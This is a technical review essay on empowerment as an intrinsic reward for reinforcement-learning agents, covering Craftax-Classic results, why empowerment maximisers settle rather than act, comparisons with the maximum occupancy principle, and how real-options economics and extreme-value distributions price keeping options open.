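The survival game is Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a test of many abilities at once. The game resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers wood, stone and ore, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition, and chooses among 17 actions. The game tracks 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe.

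In each episode, the seeking policy acted for 100 steps, then a skill acted for up to 900 more. After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode, although it never received a reward for them. Ji and colleagues put the best earlier result for an agent without external rewards at about 5.5 achievements. That result came from a curiosity method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026; this is Faisal Mohamed, not the Shakir Mohamed of the 2015 paper). That method rewards an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict, not for having control over that future.

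In one episode that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. The researchers then ran several skills separately from that point. Across these runs, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept and woke up, and defeated an enemy. In other episodes, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which the researchers call building a house. Agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons.

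Much of this fits the shop example. The classifier compared states that were 20 steps apart on average, because its discount factor was 0.95. Finding a tree or a seam of coal can take longer than that, so materials the agent already carries add much more to the estimate than materials it has yet to gather. Building a crafting table uses up wood but brings a whole set of tools within reach, so it is like going through the one-way door into the larger hall.

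The sword is harder to explain because the agent can't turn it back into wood and no other tool requires one. By the counting argument, the agent should have kept the wood. The sword may have made up for the lost options by making death less likely. Or the seeking policy may have learned only an approximate version of its objective. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

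The method also rewards the agent only for resources it has learned to use. If the agent had not learned any skill that uses iron, having iron would barely raise the estimate, even though iron would give a perfect player more control. What the seeking policy gathers therefore depends on how good the skills are at the time.

### How much of the result did the inventory build in?

An agent can't control the contents of its inventory without putting something in it, so measuring empowerment over the inventory alone already favours gathering.

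The choice of variables also favours a high score. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists the 22 achievements in Crafter. Six are for collecting a material and six for making a tool, and all 12 add a new kind of item to the inventory. Four more are for placing a table, a furnace, a plant or a stone, which uses up materials. The other six need not change the inventory: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, waking up, defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton. The curiosity method had no such guidance, since Mohamed and colleagues describe the game's observation as the full set of 1,345 numbers. Part of the lead of about two achievements may therefore come from the choice of variables.

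The amount of training also differed. To train the classifier, Ji and colleagues copied states from the game and ran fresh skills from the copies. This added 0.9 simulated steps for each step of normal play. They left these extra steps out of the total, so the simulator had run for about 1.9 billion steps by the billion-step mark.

A more serious problem is that the achievement score did not track empowerment. The average reward of the skills is a lower limit on empowerment only if that reward includes a correction for how well other labels would have fitted the same result. The correction discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out for the first 600 million steps, then phased it in, reaching 40 percent of its full weight at one billion steps and full weight at 1.6 billion. When they never applied it, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but the values it maximised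 were no longer estimates of empowerment. When they applied it in full from the start, the agent learned far fewer. In another variant, the estimated empowerment collapsed while the achievement score stayed high. The method produces capable behaviour, but the achievement score is weak evidence that maximising empowerment was the cause.

The evidence is stronger for some behaviours than for others. The achievement scores are averages over five training runs, with 128 randomly generated worlds for each. The main illustrations of gathering, house-building and fighting each come from a single run. Selected images from the other four runs also show agents placing tiles, but Ji and colleagues do not report how often agents built anything that could shelter them.

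The houses are also weaker evidence than they look because the skills built them, not the policy that seeks empowerment, and they appeared early in training. If "early" means within the first 600 million steps, the correction was still switched off. Placing a plant uses up a sapling and placing a table uses up wood, so both are easy ways for a skill to change the inventory recognisably. A ring of plants and tables could be a by-product of that, which is a simpler explanation than defence. Building is also not unique to empowerment, since Hafner saw agents trained on Crafter's own reward build houses, tunnels, bridges and plantations.

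The choice of variables explains survival less than any other behaviour. Staying healthy and killing zombies did not count as outcomes, but the agents still fought and dodged, presumably because a dead agent cannot control its inventory. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to make the more complex tools, so the empowered agent's crafting was not just a side effect of staying alive.

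The lava world gives cleaner evidence that gathering can follow from the objective itself, because the agent there collected blocks even though only its location counted. A comparable test in Craftax-Classic would count only the agent's location, not its inventory. If the argument from the shop is right, the agent should still collect stone when it needs it to cross water, but should ignore saplings.

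## Does an agent that maximises its options ever use them?

In the survival game, the agent used its options mostly through skills trained on a separate objective. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to use an option for its own sake. Once it reaches the state with the most options, it can do no better than stay there.

### Why staying is optimal

Let M be the highest empowerment of any state the agent can ever reach, and γ the discount factor. No step can bring a reward of more than M, so the agent's total is at most

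M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays in a state worth M reaches this limit. If every other state is worth less, any policy that leaves that state does worse.

In an empty room of five by five cells, an agent with a two-step horizon can reach 13 cells from the centre, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment. Every other cell scores lower. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that stays in the centre accumulates 74.0 bits. If it instead walks to a corner and straight back, it passes through cells from which it can reach 12, 11, 8, 6, 8, 11 and 12 cells. This lowers its total by 2.6 bits to 71.4, and the trip adds no reward to make up for the loss.

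The agent's actions affect this total only through the states they lead to. The centre is worth 3.70 bits because the agent could walk to any of 13 cells, and actually walking to one adds nothing. The reward depends on potential empowerment, not effective empowerment.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment also measures how much time an agent would save, on average, in reaching later states by committing to one skill. A hiker who picks one trail from the peak gets to the places along it sooner than a hiker who picks trails at random. Hoarding options therefore looks odd, because a hiker who maximises potential empowerment never sets off, yet is rewarded at every step for the time that committing to a trail could save.

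Sometimes an agent can do as well by moving as by staying. In a room of nine by nine cells, the 25 cells nearest the centre all have an empowerment of 3.70 bits at a two-step horizon. An agent would get the same total whether it broke ties at random and roamed over all of these cells, or broke ties in favour of staying and stood still.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* predicts that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck on an object with many controllable states, such as a switch with many settings. A similar tie arises in this case. If the agent can turn the switch to any of 64 settings in one step, standing next to it is worth at least 6 bits, whatever the current setting. The agent therefore has a reason to go to the switch and stay there, but no reason to turn it.

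### When the agent moves anyway

The proof assumes that the agent can remain in its best state, but often it can't. A pole balanced on a cart starts to fall unless the agent keeps pushing the cart to correct it. An agent on a conveyor belt might have to walk against the belt constantly to stay in place. Such agents exert control at every step, but only to preserve the control they have.

Energy has a similar effect. If every step uses a unit of energy, even standing still, the agent can't stay in the same state, because its energy level is part of the state. Suppose it looks five steps ahead on a large open floor without food and can move in eight directions or stand still. With plenty of energy it can reach 121 cells, which is 6.92 bits. With two units left it can reach only 25 cells, or 4.64 bits, and with none it can't move at all. An agent that can find food therefore has a reason to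 go and eat. Eating uses up the food, but it preserves many more options than it removes.

The world can also change around the agent, as it did when lava spread through the block world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that other agents could have the same effect. They make the results of the agent's actions harder to predict, which lowers its empowerment, and they compete for resources, so the agent has to defend its position or find a new one.

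An agent also moves if it can reach a better state, and under the discounted sum it will cross worse states to get there. But it has to know that the better state exists. *Active Inference* describes an agent whose subjective empowerment rises as it explores. It explores because it has a different objective, active inference, under which it acts to reduce its uncertainty and make its observations match its expectations. An agent that maximises only empowerment has no such reason to explore, and if it stands still, it never tests whether it can really do the things it counts as options.

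### An objective that rewards use

A rival objective rewards the variety of what an agent actually does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call it the maximum occupancy principle. (They released an earlier version in 2022.)

In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) argue that movement, in a broad sense that includes thinking, is the objective, and that food is a means to keep moving. Their evidence comes partly from experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish kept moving although every location was equally rewarding.

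An occupancy agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over all future steps t. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action in its current state. H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each matters. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state gets nothing from the first term, so the best policy is normally random. It favours actions that lead to states with more variety ahead.

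Empowerment and occupancy agents behave differently in the hub with seven rooms. Suppose the doors are unlocked, the discount factor is 0.95, α is 1 and β is 0. An empowerment agent with a one-step horizon stays in the hub forever. When an occupancy agent is in the hub, it stays there on 27 percent of steps and otherwise enters a room at random. When it is in a room, it returns to the hub on 72 percent of steps, so in the long run it spends about half its time in the rooms.

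If the doors lock, the occupancy agent still uses them. At each step it has a 17 percent chance of entering one of the rooms, so on average it commits itself permanently after about six steps. It enters because staying in the hub forever offers no variety, and the doors are its only other actions. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the chance to about 5 percent a step, but the agent still ends up in a locked room eventually. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that occupancy agents naturally avoid absorbing states. In this example the agent avoids them only to a degree, and it enters one for variety, not because the room contains anything useful.

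With β above zero, the agent is also rewarded for outcomes it doesn't control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid with one room where the agent moved at random whatever it did. Raising β attracted the agent to that room, although agents that gave enough weight to the future spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. An agent that maximises empowerment isn't attracted to this kind of noise.

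### Four rooms, a pole and two food sources

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two objectives in two simulated worlds. One was a grid of four rooms, each with a food source in a corner. The agent could stand still or move in any of eight directions. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when its energy ran out.

The empowerment agent used the original open-loop definition of empowerment with a horizon of five steps, which gives 59,049 action sequences. At each step it compared the states it could reach next, moved to the one with the highest empowerment, and broke ties at random. It started with 30 units of energy in the middle of a room. It alternated between there and the food source, and visited only a small part of the grid. The occupancy agent entered all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went to the food with little or no variation in its route.

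The other world was a cart with a pole, in which the agent died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead and assumed each would last 0.2 seconds. It kept the pole nearly upright with constant small adjustments, and its path was highly predictable. The only randomness came from errors in estimating empowerment, so a better estimate would have made the agent even more predictable. The occupancy agent moved along much of the track and swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers describe as dancing.

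An earlier workshop paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023), reports the same contrast in a cart-pole and a grid world.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote added uncertainty about food. Their world was a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source was sometimes full and sometimes empty, and the agent had to go there to find out which. The agent could hold at most 30 units of energy, lost one per step and gained 15 from a full source.

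The empowerment agent, again with a five-step horizon, went to one food source and explored only the area around it. The occupancy agent visited both sources and often switched between them. It wandered widely when its energy was above about 15 units and headed for food when it was lower.

| World | Empowerment horizon | Empowerment agent | Occupancy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food | 5 steps | Alternates between the middle of one room and its food | Visits all four rooms |
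| Cart and pole | 3 actions of 0.2 seconds | Keeps the pole near upright | Swings the pole and travels along the track |
| Two uncertain food sources | 5 steps | Stays near one source | Travels between both sources |

The most precise figures in the study by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare the occupancy agent with an active inference agent that had a similar lifespan. The occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and spent 26 percent of its time on a food source, while the active inference agent made 3.8 trips and spent 41 percent of its time on one. For the empowerment agent, the researchers give maps of where it went, its average survival time and a sample path, but no count of trips. They describe its behaviour as qualitatively similar to that of the active inference agent.

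### How fair are the comparisons?

Moreno-Bote is an author of all three comparisons and a leading proponent of the maximum occupancy principle. The studies also evaluate the agents largely by how variable their behaviour is, which is close to what an occupancy agent maximises.

An agent can behave predictably and still use many of its options. A courier who visits a thousand addresses in a fixed order, for example, is completely predictable. Any agent that always picks the highest-scoring action is predictable except when there are ties, whatever the score measures. Where an agent goes is a better test of whether it uses its options. By that test, the grid experiments support the claim that empowerment agents settle, because the agents visited only a small part of the available space.

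The difference between the agents in the food experiment may come partly from how far ahead they looked. The occupancy agent had a discount factor of 0.99, so it planned about 100 steps ahead, while the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead. The two food sources are eight steps apart, so an empowerment agent at one source couldn't take the other into account. A ten-step horizon would have covered both, but the researchers considered it too computationally demanding because it would have meant checking about 9.8 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125.

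It's unclear what a longer horizon would change. If only location counted, every cell would score the same at ten steps, because the agent could get from any cell to any other. Any preference would have to come from energy and food. Energy must already matter at five steps, because otherwise a corner, from which the agent can reach 19 cells, would be worse than the centre, from which it can reach 25. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say the agent favours the food source because it has more control there. They also report that the contrast between the agents held for other energy limits and food supplies.

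Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that empowerment can't be a sum of rewards over time, because the information that a path of actions carries about a path of states is not the sum of the information at each step. This doesn't rule out the discounted sum that Ji and colleagues use, which adds up the scores of successive states and isn't meant to measure the information in the path. The proof shows that an agent that maximises this discounted sum also stays in its best state when it can, so the settling did not depend on comparing only the next states.

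The best independent evidence comes from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, by Ji, Lin and colleagues, who had no stake in the occupancy principle. Their ant-like robot also settled in the centre of its arena, although it used learned policies and a different horizon, and had a much more complicated body than the agents in the grids. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their own simulated four-legged robot to maximise occupancy, and it walked, jumped and spun. They didn't train an empowerment agent with the same body, so the two results come from different set-ups.

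More variety can also shorten an agent's life. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how randomly their active inference agent acted. The most random version survived 539 steps on average, and the least random survived 4,883. The occupancy agent lived about as long as one of the more random versions. It used the grid more widely than active inference agents with similar lifespans, but much more cautious agents lived far longer.

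### Variety of what?

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Alex Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and the occupancy principle are all ways of favouring high entropy, meaning variety, within some limit. Empowerment favours varied observations as long as the agent controls them, while active inference favours variety as long as the agent's observations fit its model of what it should observe. The occupancy principle has no explicit limit, but Kiefer argues that its designers build one in by separating the agent from its environment and treating death as a state with no variety.

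Kiefer also makes two criticisms of the 2024 experiments. The agents could see the whole state of the world, so the part of active inference that deals with uncertainty had no effect. And β was zero by default, so the occupancy agents maximised only the variety of their actions. The 2026 experiment with hidden food addresses only the first criticism, because it also sets β to zero.

Kiefer suggests that empowerment, too, maximises the variety of an agent's actions. This is consistent with the finding that empowerment agents are predictable, because an agent varies its actions only in the calculation that scores a state, and the finding concerns the actions it then takes.

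The occupancy formula can also approximate empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β makes the agent prefer actions with predictable results, as empowerment does. But the formula still rewards varied actions. In a deterministic world the β term is zero for any β, so in the hub with unlocked doors this agent would still spend about half its time in the rooms.

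## When is an option worth keeping open?

Waiting before an irreversible choice is often sensible, and real-options theory, which comes from economics, explains when. It treats the chance to make such a choice as an asset that has its own value and disappears once someone makes the choice. ("Real" distinguishes land, mines and factories from financial contracts.) The theory provides a standard for judging whether anyone, including an agent that maximises empowerment, is right to hold on to options.

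The theory has two origins. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and Claude Henry's work of the same year examine decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They show that planners who expect to learn more about the area's value have an extra reason to preserve it for now. Financial economists reached a similar result about business investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) brought to a wide audience.

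In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out that a government can reverse a decision to put off building a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida, but can't reverse the damage from building it. They conclude that the government should build the canal only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

### A project worth 180 or 60

Suppose a project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chance. Its expected value is 120, so an investor who commits now gains 20 on average. Under the standard business rule, which is to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, the investor should go ahead.

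Now suppose the investor can wait one period and find out the true value. If it is 180, the investor pays 100 and gains 80. If it is 60, the investor keeps the money and gains nothing. The average gain is 40, but it comes one period later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 36 today. Waiting is therefore worth 16 more than committing. The advantage comes from avoiding a loss of 40 in the bad case. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the investor compares only averages.

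*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates two effects that this figure of 16 combines. If the investor waited but learned nothing, the project would be worth 20 on average one period later, or 18 today, so delay alone costs 2. Learning raises the value of waiting from 18 to 36, a gain of 18, which makes the net advantage of waiting 18 − 2 = 16. Environmental economists call the gain of 18 the quasi-option value, while the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense is the net 16.

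Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger, building on an earlier correction by other economists, shows that they differ in a way that affects decisions. The prospect of learning something useful is not enough to justify a delay. With a discount factor of 0.4, waiting is worth 16 if the investor learns the project's value and 8 otherwise. Learning therefore adds 8 to the value of waiting, but the investor should still commit now, because doing so is worth 20.

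### Changing one condition at a time

| Change to the example | Commit now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 36 | Wait |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 20 | 18 | Commit |
| The investor can undo the commitment free of charge | 40 | 36 | Commit |
| The project is worth 130 or 110 | 20 | 18 | Commit |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Keeping the option open costs 20 | 20 | 16 | Commit |

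If the investor can undo the commitment and get the whole cost back with interest, they have no reason to wait. They can commit at once, keep the project if it is worth 180 and return it if it is worth 60, for an average gain of 40. A commitment can also be partly reversible. If the investor could recover only part of the cost, committing at once would still be better than waiting as long as the refund was worth more than 92 in today's money.

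Uncertainty justifies waiting only if new information could change the decision. A project worth either 130 or 110 is uncertain, but the investor would go ahead in both cases, so waiting to find out brings no benefit. A wider spread makes waiting more valuable. If the project is worth either 220 or 20, the average is still 120 and committing still yields 20, but waiting yields 54. The good case has improved, and an investor who waits loses nothing in the bad case, however bad it is.

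Waiting can be worthwhile even if the news it brings is imperfect, as long as the news is reliable enough. Suppose waiting produces only a forecast that is equally reliable in good and bad cases. If the forecast is right 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 25.2, which is still more than 20. If it is right less than about 70 percent of the time, the investor should commit without it.

In the original example, waiting is worth 16 more than committing, so the investor should commit now if keeping the option open costs more than 16, for example in rent or storage. The investor should also commit now if there is more than a 44 percent chance that a rival will take the opportunity first.

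An investor should therefore keep an option open only if the choice is at least partly irreversible, its value is uncertain, and waiting is likely to bring information that could change the decision. Even then, the information has to be worth more than the delay costs. Fisher makes the link between learning and flexibility explicit. The ability to postpone is valuable only because the investor learns by waiting, and the information is valuable only because the investor is still free to act on it. (It can also pay to delay a project whose cost is certain to fall, but this is a question of timing and would be true without any uncertainty.)

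### When to stop waiting

The original example has an obvious moment to decide, because all uncertainty disappears after one period, but an investor should not always wait for it. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, starting immediately. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now yields $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386.

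Pindyck compares the chance to build with a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory exercises the option and ends it. An investor should therefore count the lost option, worth $386, as part of the cost. The full cost is then $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth.

But if the factory cost less than $642, the investor should build it at once, even though the future is uncertain, because the year's income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad outcome. The same is true if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent.

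In practice, uncertainty rarely disappears on a set date. McDonald and Siegel model a project whose value keeps changing by random percentages. The investor knows the current value but can never be certain of future values, so waiting for certainty would mean never investing. The best rule is to set a threshold and invest as soon as the value reaches it.

To find the threshold, let I be the cost of the project, V its current value, and C the value at which the investor plans to act. The plan is worth

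(C − I) × (V / C)^β.

The first factor is the gain on investing. The second discounts this gain for the time the value takes to reach C, and for the chance that it never does. The exponent β is greater than 1 and depends on the discount rate and on how fast and how erratically the value changes. A higher C increases the gain but makes the investor wait longer for it. The best compromise is

C* = I × β / (β − 1).

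Suppose β is 2 and both the cost and the current value are 100. Planning to invest when the value reaches 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)² = 22.2 today. Waiting for 200 is worth 25, and waiting for 300 is worth 22.2. The best threshold is 200, twice the cost, so the opportunity is worth 25 today even though investing immediately would yield no profit.

McDonald and Siegel find that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. They obtain this result for a project with no expected growth in value, a discount rate of 2 percent a year and yearly fluctuations of about 14 percent, which is less than they give for the stock market. Their 1986 journal version reaches the same conclusion. The threshold depends heavily on how much the investor loses by waiting. If the value is expected to fall by 5 percent a year, the threshold drops to about 1.2 times the cost, and at 25 percent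 a year it drops to 1.04 times. A risk that the opportunity will suddenly vanish has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With no expected growth, a 3 percent chance of this each year lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.56 times the cost.

If waiting costs nothing, there is no finite threshold for investing. Pindyck considers a project whose value is expected to grow at the rate of return that investors require. An investor loses nothing by holding the option instead of the project, and so should never invest, however valuable the project becomes. In this case, β falls to 1 and C* becomes infinite.

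Greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable but also raises the threshold for using it. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices had become harder to predict, so the right to drill was worth more and drilling was less attractive.

Holding many unused options can therefore be rational, and an investor who follows the best rule may never act. In the example with a threshold of 200, a project that starts at 100 has only an even chance of ever reaching it, so inaction alone is poor evidence of a mistake. A better test is whether a realistic change in the project's value or in the cost of waiting would lead the investor to act.

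A learning algorithm can learn a threshold of this kind, but only if it tries stopping. In *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models*, Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026) study a firm that can leave a market at any time in return for a lump sum. An algorithm that never leaves never receives the lump sum, so it gets no experience of what leaving is worth. They add a reward for randomness in the timing of the exit, and prove that as this reward shrinks to zero, the best exit rule approaches the classical threshold.

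### Paying to learn

So far the investor has learned by waiting, but sometimes the only way to learn is to try something. Suppose the investor can find out whether the project is worth 180 or 60 only by running a small trial that costs 10 and takes one period. Waiting without a trial is then worth 18, committing at once is worth 20, and running the trial is worth 36 − 10 = 26. The investor should be willing to pay up to 36 − 20 = 16 for the trial.

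*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology improves quickly. A company can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment brings immediate income, but the installed system may benefit from only part of later progress. Waiting and running a pilot both let the company see how far the technology has come before it decides, and a pilot also builds skills it will need if it deploys later. A pilot is better than waiting only if those skills are worth more than the pilot costs.

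In one of Tewari's numerical cases, a system installed today would capture a fifth of later progress. The pilot is worth 0.117 units, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system would capture four-fifths of later progress, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real companies. He also works for a firm that invests in AI. Still, the model shows that uncertainty can be a reason to make a small commitment instead of none.

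### Options that nobody exercises

A trial is worth its cost only if the investor is prepared to abandon the project if the result is bad. An investor who pays 10 for the trial and then goes ahead whatever the result gets 18 − 10 = 8, which is worse than committing at once or waiting without a trial.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn that companies often mistake staged investments for options. They argue that a series of investments does not count as a real option merely because each one follows from the last. Investing in stages limits a company's losses only if there is a real possibility that it will stop.

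Stopping is hard partly because nobody can prove that a project will never succeed. If a new technology misses a target, its developers can ask for more time, try another design or look for different customers. Most research projects also lack the expiry date that a financial option has. Ending a project may end its manager's career, even if it matters little to an executive who has many others. At one technology company, Adner and Levinthal heard managers use "death row" for projects that kept going after the company had formally recognised that they needed to end.

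Companies can set deadlines, milestones and a narrow purpose in advance, but these may force them to abandon a project just as it turns up something valuable that nobody had planned for. Adner and Levinthal therefore think real options theory suits a foreign factory or a technology licence better than open-ended research. When commentators treated the difficulty as one of implementation, Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that the trade-off is strategic. An experiment that uncovers new possibilities differs from an investment that gives access to possibilities fixed in advance.

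They focus mainly on projects that companies fail to abandon, but the same reasoning applies to opportunities that nobody takes. Tewari concludes more broadly from their work that a real option requires a meaningful decision about whether to exercise it. He recommends that a company specify which observable result would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end the pilot.

In the original example, waiting is worth 36 only if the investor acts on good news as well as bad. An investor who learns that the project is worth 180 but keeps waiting forever gains nothing, and would have done better to commit at the start without knowing the project's value.

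## Does empowerment put the right value on options?

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so going from one outcome to two adds one bit, and so does going from 512 to 1,024. Real-options theory values options by what the agent expects to gain from using one of them. If the agent will learn the value of each of k outcomes and then pick the best, having those options is worth the expected value of the best outcome, which depends on what the agent believes about the outcomes' values beforehand.

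### The belief that makes the logarithm exact

The logarithm is exactly right, up to a constant, if the worths are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of a year. A single draw falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The best of k draws falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability

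[exp(−e⁻ˣ)]ᵏ = exp(−k e⁻ˣ) = exp(−e^−(x − ln k)).

The best of k draws follows the original distribution shifted up by ln k. A single draw averages 0.577, so the best of k averages ln k + 0.577. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) gives the same derivation in its analysis of learning algorithms that add random noise to their scores.

Since ln k is 0.693 times log₂ k, every bit of empowerment is worth 0.693 units under this belief. In the hub with seven locking rooms, the agent has eight outcomes, and the best of them is worth 2.66 on average. Inside a room it has one outcome, worth 0.58. The difference is 2.08, which is 3 bits at 0.693 each. (If the worths varied twice as widely, each bit would be worth twice as much.)

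Economists know this calculation from the logit model of consumer choice, in which an option's worth to a person is an average that everyone shares plus a personal term drawn from a Gumbel distribution. *The role of entropy in the logit model* (Galichon, 2026) shows that the expected worth of the best option is ln(e^U₁ + … + e^Uₖ), where U₁ to Uₖ are the shared averages and the personal terms average zero. This is also the maximum, over all possible choice probabilities, of average worth plus entropy. If all the shared averages are equal, only the entropy can vary, and its maximum is ln k. In a deterministic world, empowerment is this maximum converted to bits, so it puts the right value on options for an agent that expects every outcome to be equally good.

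The value of having other options falls quickly if the agent expects one outcome to be better than the rest. Suppose one room is worth 3 on average and the other seven outcomes average 0. The best of all eight is then worth ln(e³ + 7) = 3.30, so the other seven add only 0.30 to the favoured room's value. If the favoured room averages 5, they add 0.05. The hub's empowerment is 3 bits in both cases.

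In *Welfare, Benefit and Freedom of Choice*, Erlander (2010) builds a measure of welfare for transport planning from the same two parts. Erlander calls low expected cost "achievement" and entropy "freedom of choice". Empowerment has no counterpart to achievement.

### Other beliefs, other prices

If each outcome's worth is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of k draws falls below x with probability xᵏ, so its average is k/(k + 1). Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the values for one and two draws, 1/2 and 2/3, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The best of eight outcomes is worth 0.889 on average and the best of sixteen is worth 0.941, so the second eight add only 0.05. Further outcomes could raise the 0.889 by at most about 0.11, however many there were, because no outcome can be worth more than 1.

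The table shows how much the expected value of the best outcome rises when the number of outcomes doubles. The units differ between rows, so the last column divides the later gain by the earlier one.

| Distribution of worths | Gain from 1 to 2 | Gain from 8 to 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Standard normal | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Standard Gumbel | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
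| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Fréchet with exponent 2 | 0.73 | 2.08 | 2.83 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If worths are exponentially distributed, the average worth of the best option grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of options. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a paper on experiments in two-sided markets, uses the exact average for the best of k options, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, or about ln k + 0.577 for large k. If worths are normally distributed, each doubling of k adds less than the one before, though the decline is slow.

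The Fréchet distribution has a much heavier upper tail, so a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. With an exponent of 2, the value of the best of k outcomes grows with the square root of k, so having four times as many outcomes doubles it. Empowerment undervalues large collections of options here, but overvalues them when the value of an outcome has an upper limit.

All these figures assume that the worths are independent. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) gives a limit that holds for any dependence between them. For exponential worths, it implies that the best of k can't average more than ln k + 1. Eight outcomes are therefore worth at most 3.08, compared with 2.72 if they are independent. Dependence can lower the figure by much more than it can raise it. If all eight outcomes always have the same worth, together they are worth only 1, the same as a single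 outcome. An agent that counts distinguishable outcomes ignores this. In the shop, a fourth kind of good adds the same empowerment whether it is a medicine or a candle in another colour.

If an agent knows its task and can already achieve it, further options add no value. Suppose one outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. The best outcome in any set that contains the useful one is worth 1, whether the set has two members or two million, but the larger set has about 20 more bits of empowerment. A spare route to the useful outcome might be valuable as insurance, but an empowerment-maximising agent that believes its world is deterministic would give it no credit, because it adds no new outcome.

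### A taste for larger menus

Economists studied preferences for larger sets of options long before anyone defined empowerment. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. A person who knows what they will want should value a menu by its best item. Kreps allows for people who never prefer part of a menu to the whole, and who may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. For example, someone may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them.

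Kreps proved that a person whose choices follow this pattern, and also meet a consistency condition, chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by what its best item would be worth under each taste they might turn out to have. An agent that ranks menus by the number of items fits this description, so in a deterministic world, an agent that maximises empowerment behaves as if it didn't yet know what it would want. This is only a way to represent its choices. An agent that maximises nothing but empowerment never discovers its tastes.

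The theorem supports empowerment's ranking of menus, but not its use of the logarithm to value them. Suppose exactly one of N outcomes will be worth 1, each is equally likely to be that one, and the rest will be worth nothing. A menu of k outcomes is then worth k/N. Larger menus are still better, but each extra outcome adds the same amount, whereas under the logarithm each adds less than the one before.

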